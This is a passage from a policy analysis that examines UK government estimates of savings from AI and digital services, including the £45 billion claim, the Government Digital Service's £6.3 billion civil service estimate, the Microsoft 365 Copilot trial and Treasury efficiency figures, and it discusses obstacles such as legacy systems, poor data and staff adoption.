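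The Treasury did not commit to the £45 billion figure. When a peer asked whether the fiscal forecasts included it, Livermore (2025), in *Electronic Government*, described it as long-term potential and left the fiscal judgement to the independent Office for Budget Responsibility. Jones (2025), in *Public Sector*, gave a similar reply about its absence from that year's Spending Review, which instead set departments a target of at least 5 per cent in savings and efficiencies by 2028–29. This caution was sensible, because nobody can budget for a saving with no date and an unknown cost. The Science, Innovation and Technology Committee's *Rewiring the state* (2026) later listed hype, including the £45 billion claim, as one of four barriers to digital government.

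### The £6.3 billion estimate for the civil service

The Government Digital Service has since made a narrower estimate in the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* (2026), guidance for officials who write business cases. Its analysts used a large language model to identify more than 1.5 million tasks in 200,000 civil service job descriptions and to score each task for how far current AI tools could do it or help with it. They estimated potential savings of £6.3 billion a year, made up of £1.1 billion in lower costs and £5.2 billion in productivity gains.

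This method improves on the Turing index in one respect, because its scores are based directly on what AI could do, not on whether a task is routine. It also covers the whole civil service, including people who never handle an application. But a high score does not show how many minutes AI would save. Job descriptions are also an uncertain guide to how people spend their time, because employers write them to set out responsibilities.

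The guidance equates the £5.2 billion with 5.2 million working hours, which cannot be right, because each hour would be worth £1,000. Elsewhere it values 20 million working days at £3.1 billion, or about £21 an hour. At that rate, £5.2 billion corresponds to roughly 244 million hours. The 5.2 million hours are most likely a weekly figure, since 47 working weeks would give almost exactly 244 million hours.

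On this reading, AI would free about 144,000 person-years, more than a quarter of the civil service's time and over a hundred times the Turing figure. To match that, officials would have to save two hours on each of the Turing study's 120 million highly automatable transactions. The estimates do not strictly contradict each other, because the one-minute saving was only illustrative and the Turing study covered far less work. But both depend heavily on the time saved per task, which neither team measured.

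### Seven thousand services, many of them on paper

The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* also reports that government has more than 7,100 services, about 19 times as many as the Turing study's 377. The number of transactions is unlikely to be 19 times as high, because in 68 per cent of the services the user downloads a form and posts it, and the analysts believe that most of these have very few users. Of the other 2,300 or so services, 53 per cent offer an online channel.

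The Government Digital Service estimates that moving services fully online would save £1.5 billion a year. It had cost and usage data for only some services, so it ran a Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with different plausible values for the unknown figures. It assumed at most 90 per cent of transactions would move online. In the guidance's worked example, an online transaction costs 25p, a phone call £4 and a letter £8. The £1.5 billion is more than the £1.1 billion cost reduction expected from AI in the civil service, so ordinary web forms may save more cash than AI, although the two estimates could overlap.

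A web form does not always remove the clerical work behind it. DSIT found that people can apply for Pension Credit online, but caseworkers then have to re-enter the information into several old systems. The Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency has put over 80 per cent of its services online but still processes 45,000 items of post a day. This evidence supports the Turing study by showing that officials still do some of the recording and filing on its task lists. It also suggests that connecting the Pension Credit form to the caseworkers' systems would be a simpler remedy than AI.

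### What time diaries add

The diary survey by the Office for National Statistics gives some of the time data that the Turing study lacked. The average civil servant spends at least 34 minutes a day on three data tasks: 4.9 minutes on data entry, 15.8 on updating records and 13.7 on analysis. The first two, which are the closest to the clerical tasks that dominate the Turing lists, together take about 21 minutes, or less than 5 per cent of the working day. Caseworkers probably spend more time on them than the average, which includes policy advisers and managers, but a task that appears in most services can still take up little of each person's day.

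Time data would mend the study's assumption that all tasks take equally long. In place of the share of tasks that are routine, researchers could calculate the share of time:

time-weighted score = minutes spent on routine tasks ÷ minutes spent on all tasks

With time data, researchers could also drop the 0.75 threshold. They could estimate the minutes AI would save on each task, add them up for a typical transaction and multiply by the number of transactions. They would need task times for each service, which a general survey of public employees cannot supply. A department could get them by asking caseworkers to keep diaries for a few weeks.

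Diaries also provide a check on estimates from job descriptions. In a separate analysis of 10,000 descriptions, the Government Digital Service used a language model to estimate that civil servants spend 20 million working days a year on data tasks. That is about 40 days each for a workforce of 500,000, while the diaries imply about 18. Part of the gap arises because the model counted five kinds of data work and the diary figure covers three. The survey agrees only loosely with the model's findings, although the guidance presents it as reinforcing them.

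The Turing Institute studied the subject again in 2025 and found that AI could support up to 41 per cent of public sector tasks. This figure is an upper limit on where AI might help and doesn't measure the time saved. If those tasks took up 41 per cent of working time and AI cut that time by a fifth, staff would save about 8 per cent of their working time.

### The Copilot trial

The best-known British trial tested Microsoft 365 Copilot, an AI assistant built into programs such as Word, Outlook and Teams. From October to December 2024, 20,000 government employees in 12 organisations had access to it. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), they saved an average of 26 minutes a day, or 13 days a year.

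These savings come from a survey towards the end of the trial, which asked participants to choose a range for their average daily saving, from "none or less than 5 minutes" to "more than an hour". The analysts took the middle of each range and counted the top one as 60 minutes. Of the respondents, 17 per cent noticed no clear saving. The Government Digital Service states that the figures are self-reported, and it describes no comparison group or measurement of how much work people completed. The trial is therefore good evidence that many staff found the tool useful, but much weaker evidence of how much time it saved.

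The 2026 guidance converts the result into 1,130 person-years for the trial group, which matches 13 days for each of the 20,000 licence holders at about 230 working days per person-year. But only 7,115 people answered the survey, and they seem to have been keener users than the rest. Of the respondents, 2 per cent had never used the tool, while around a fifth of all licence holders were inactive in a typical month. If inactive users saved nothing and the rest matched the survey average, the total would be about 900 person-years. If only the respondents saved time, it would be about 400.

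The trial's 1,130 person-years and the Turing study's 1,200 cover different work, so their similarity is a coincidence. The trial figure represents about 6 per cent of the working time of 20,000 people, who saved most when drafting documents and preparing presentations. Staff who handle transactions may gain less from an office assistant. Across the benefits in the survey, about 55 per cent of middle-grade staff agreed they had experienced them, compared with about 45 per cent of staff in the junior administrative and executive grades.

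Studies that measure completed work give firmer results. The *Digital and Data Benefits framework* cites a study in which customer support agents with an AI tool handled 14 per cent more enquiries an hour. The least skilled agents improved by 34 per cent and the most skilled hardly at all. In another study, people with AI wrote business documents in 17 minutes instead of 27, and the quality rose. The support agents' work resembles that of a government contact centre, though neither study took place in a UK government department.

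Government evaluations also take a long time to appear. The Department for Business and Trade's *Redbox@DBT trial* (2026), which assesses an AI tool the department built for its staff, came out 18 months after the trial ended. AI models have improved a great deal since 2024, so these early trials may understate what current tools can do.

### Results from services in use

Some public bodies and charities have reported results from systems that the public or front-line staff already use. The first four rows come from the *Digital and Data Benefits framework* and the last from HM Treasury's *2025-26 departmental efficiency and savings performance* (2026).

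| Organisation | Change | Reported result |
|---|---|---|
| Telford and Wrekin Council | AI chatbot available at all hours | 35% fewer calls |
| Derby City Council | AI phone assistant | Handles 45% of incoming calls |
| Citizens Advice Scotland | AI-driven enquiry system | Annual costs down from £500,000 to under £30,000 |
| Police forces | Access to driving licence photos at the roadside | Over 200,000 police hours saved in three years |
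| Department for Work and Pensions | Better online services | £24 million saved in 2025–26 through fewer calls |

The three AI systems answer enquiries and do not decide applications, so they are closer to the information-based services that the Turing study set aside than to the 143 million transactions it scored. The roadside check saves time by sharing data. Officers can see the photo held by the Driver and Vehicle Licensing Agency almost instantly, whereas confirming a driver's identity used to take up to 16 minutes.

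The EU Settlement Scheme, through which EU citizens applied to stay in the UK after Brexit, is a better match. DSIT says the Home Office automated the residence check for more than 6 million people, with help from the tax and benefits departments. This shows that government can automate a step in a high-volume decision, but the review does not report how much staff time this saved.

The Treasury's figures are the most useful check on the large estimates, because they cover savings that departments report having made, after deducting the cost of making them. Departments reported £9.2 billion of efficiencies in 2025–26, of which technology and digital transformation seems to account for £366 million, or 4 per cent. Its contribution may be higher, since the Treasury counts digital redesign of services in another category and has no breakdown for £2.4 billion of the total. The National Audit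 Office has not audited the departments' figures.

Even allowing for this, the recorded savings are far below £45 billion. But they make the Turing team's figure of one minute saved per transaction seem modest. The Department for Work and Pensions' £24 million saving from fewer calls is already more than half the value of saving one minute on all 120 million transactions.

### What stands in the way

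Old computer systems are the most obvious obstacle. DSIT estimated that 28 per cent of central government systems were outdated in 2024, up from 26 per cent a year earlier. Some organisations, including the Department for Work and Pensions, spend 70 to 85 per cent of their technology budgets on upkeep, which leaves little for replacing old systems. At HM Revenue and Customs, some systems cannot share data without extra software.

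Poor data can cancel the gain from a good tool. In the same review, 70 per cent of the leaders surveyed said their organisation's data was not well coordinated or did not provide a single reliable source. If two departments hold different addresses for an applicant, a program can spot the mismatch in a second, but an official may still have to find out which is right.

Linking records between departments would help, but it requires public trust. Gilbert saw "huge value" and huge risks in connecting people's health, tax and welfare records. The Stack reported that Parliament's Public Accounts Committee had found that low public trust and a lack of transparency were hampering the government's AI plans.

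Staff also have to adopt the tools. Hill (2026), in *Why we need a Scaling State*, reports a survey of 1,265 civil servants, 30 per cent of whom used AI at work. Of those users, 59 per cent at least sometimes used tools their department had not provided. Senior support does not always secure adoption. Gilbert described a system that had backing from the prime minister and the secretary of state and got through its pilot, but never went into use because the department's digital and data team did not want it.

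A saving is cashable if it lowers spending, which freeing staff time does not necessarily do. Seventeen people who each save 26 minutes a day free up the hours of one full-time post, but the department still employs all seventeen. Only 17 per cent of the £6.3 billion in the Government Digital Service's estimate for the civil service is a reduction in costs. DSIT told Parliament that a "sizable proportion" of the £45 billion would be cashable, but gave no figure.

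Time saved on transactions is probably easier to turn into cash savings than time saved on emails, because a manager can share a queue of similar applications among fewer people. To save the money, the department still has to leave posts unfilled or cut spending on overtime or contractors. If it uses the time to clear a backlog instead, applicants get decisions sooner and the budget stays the same.
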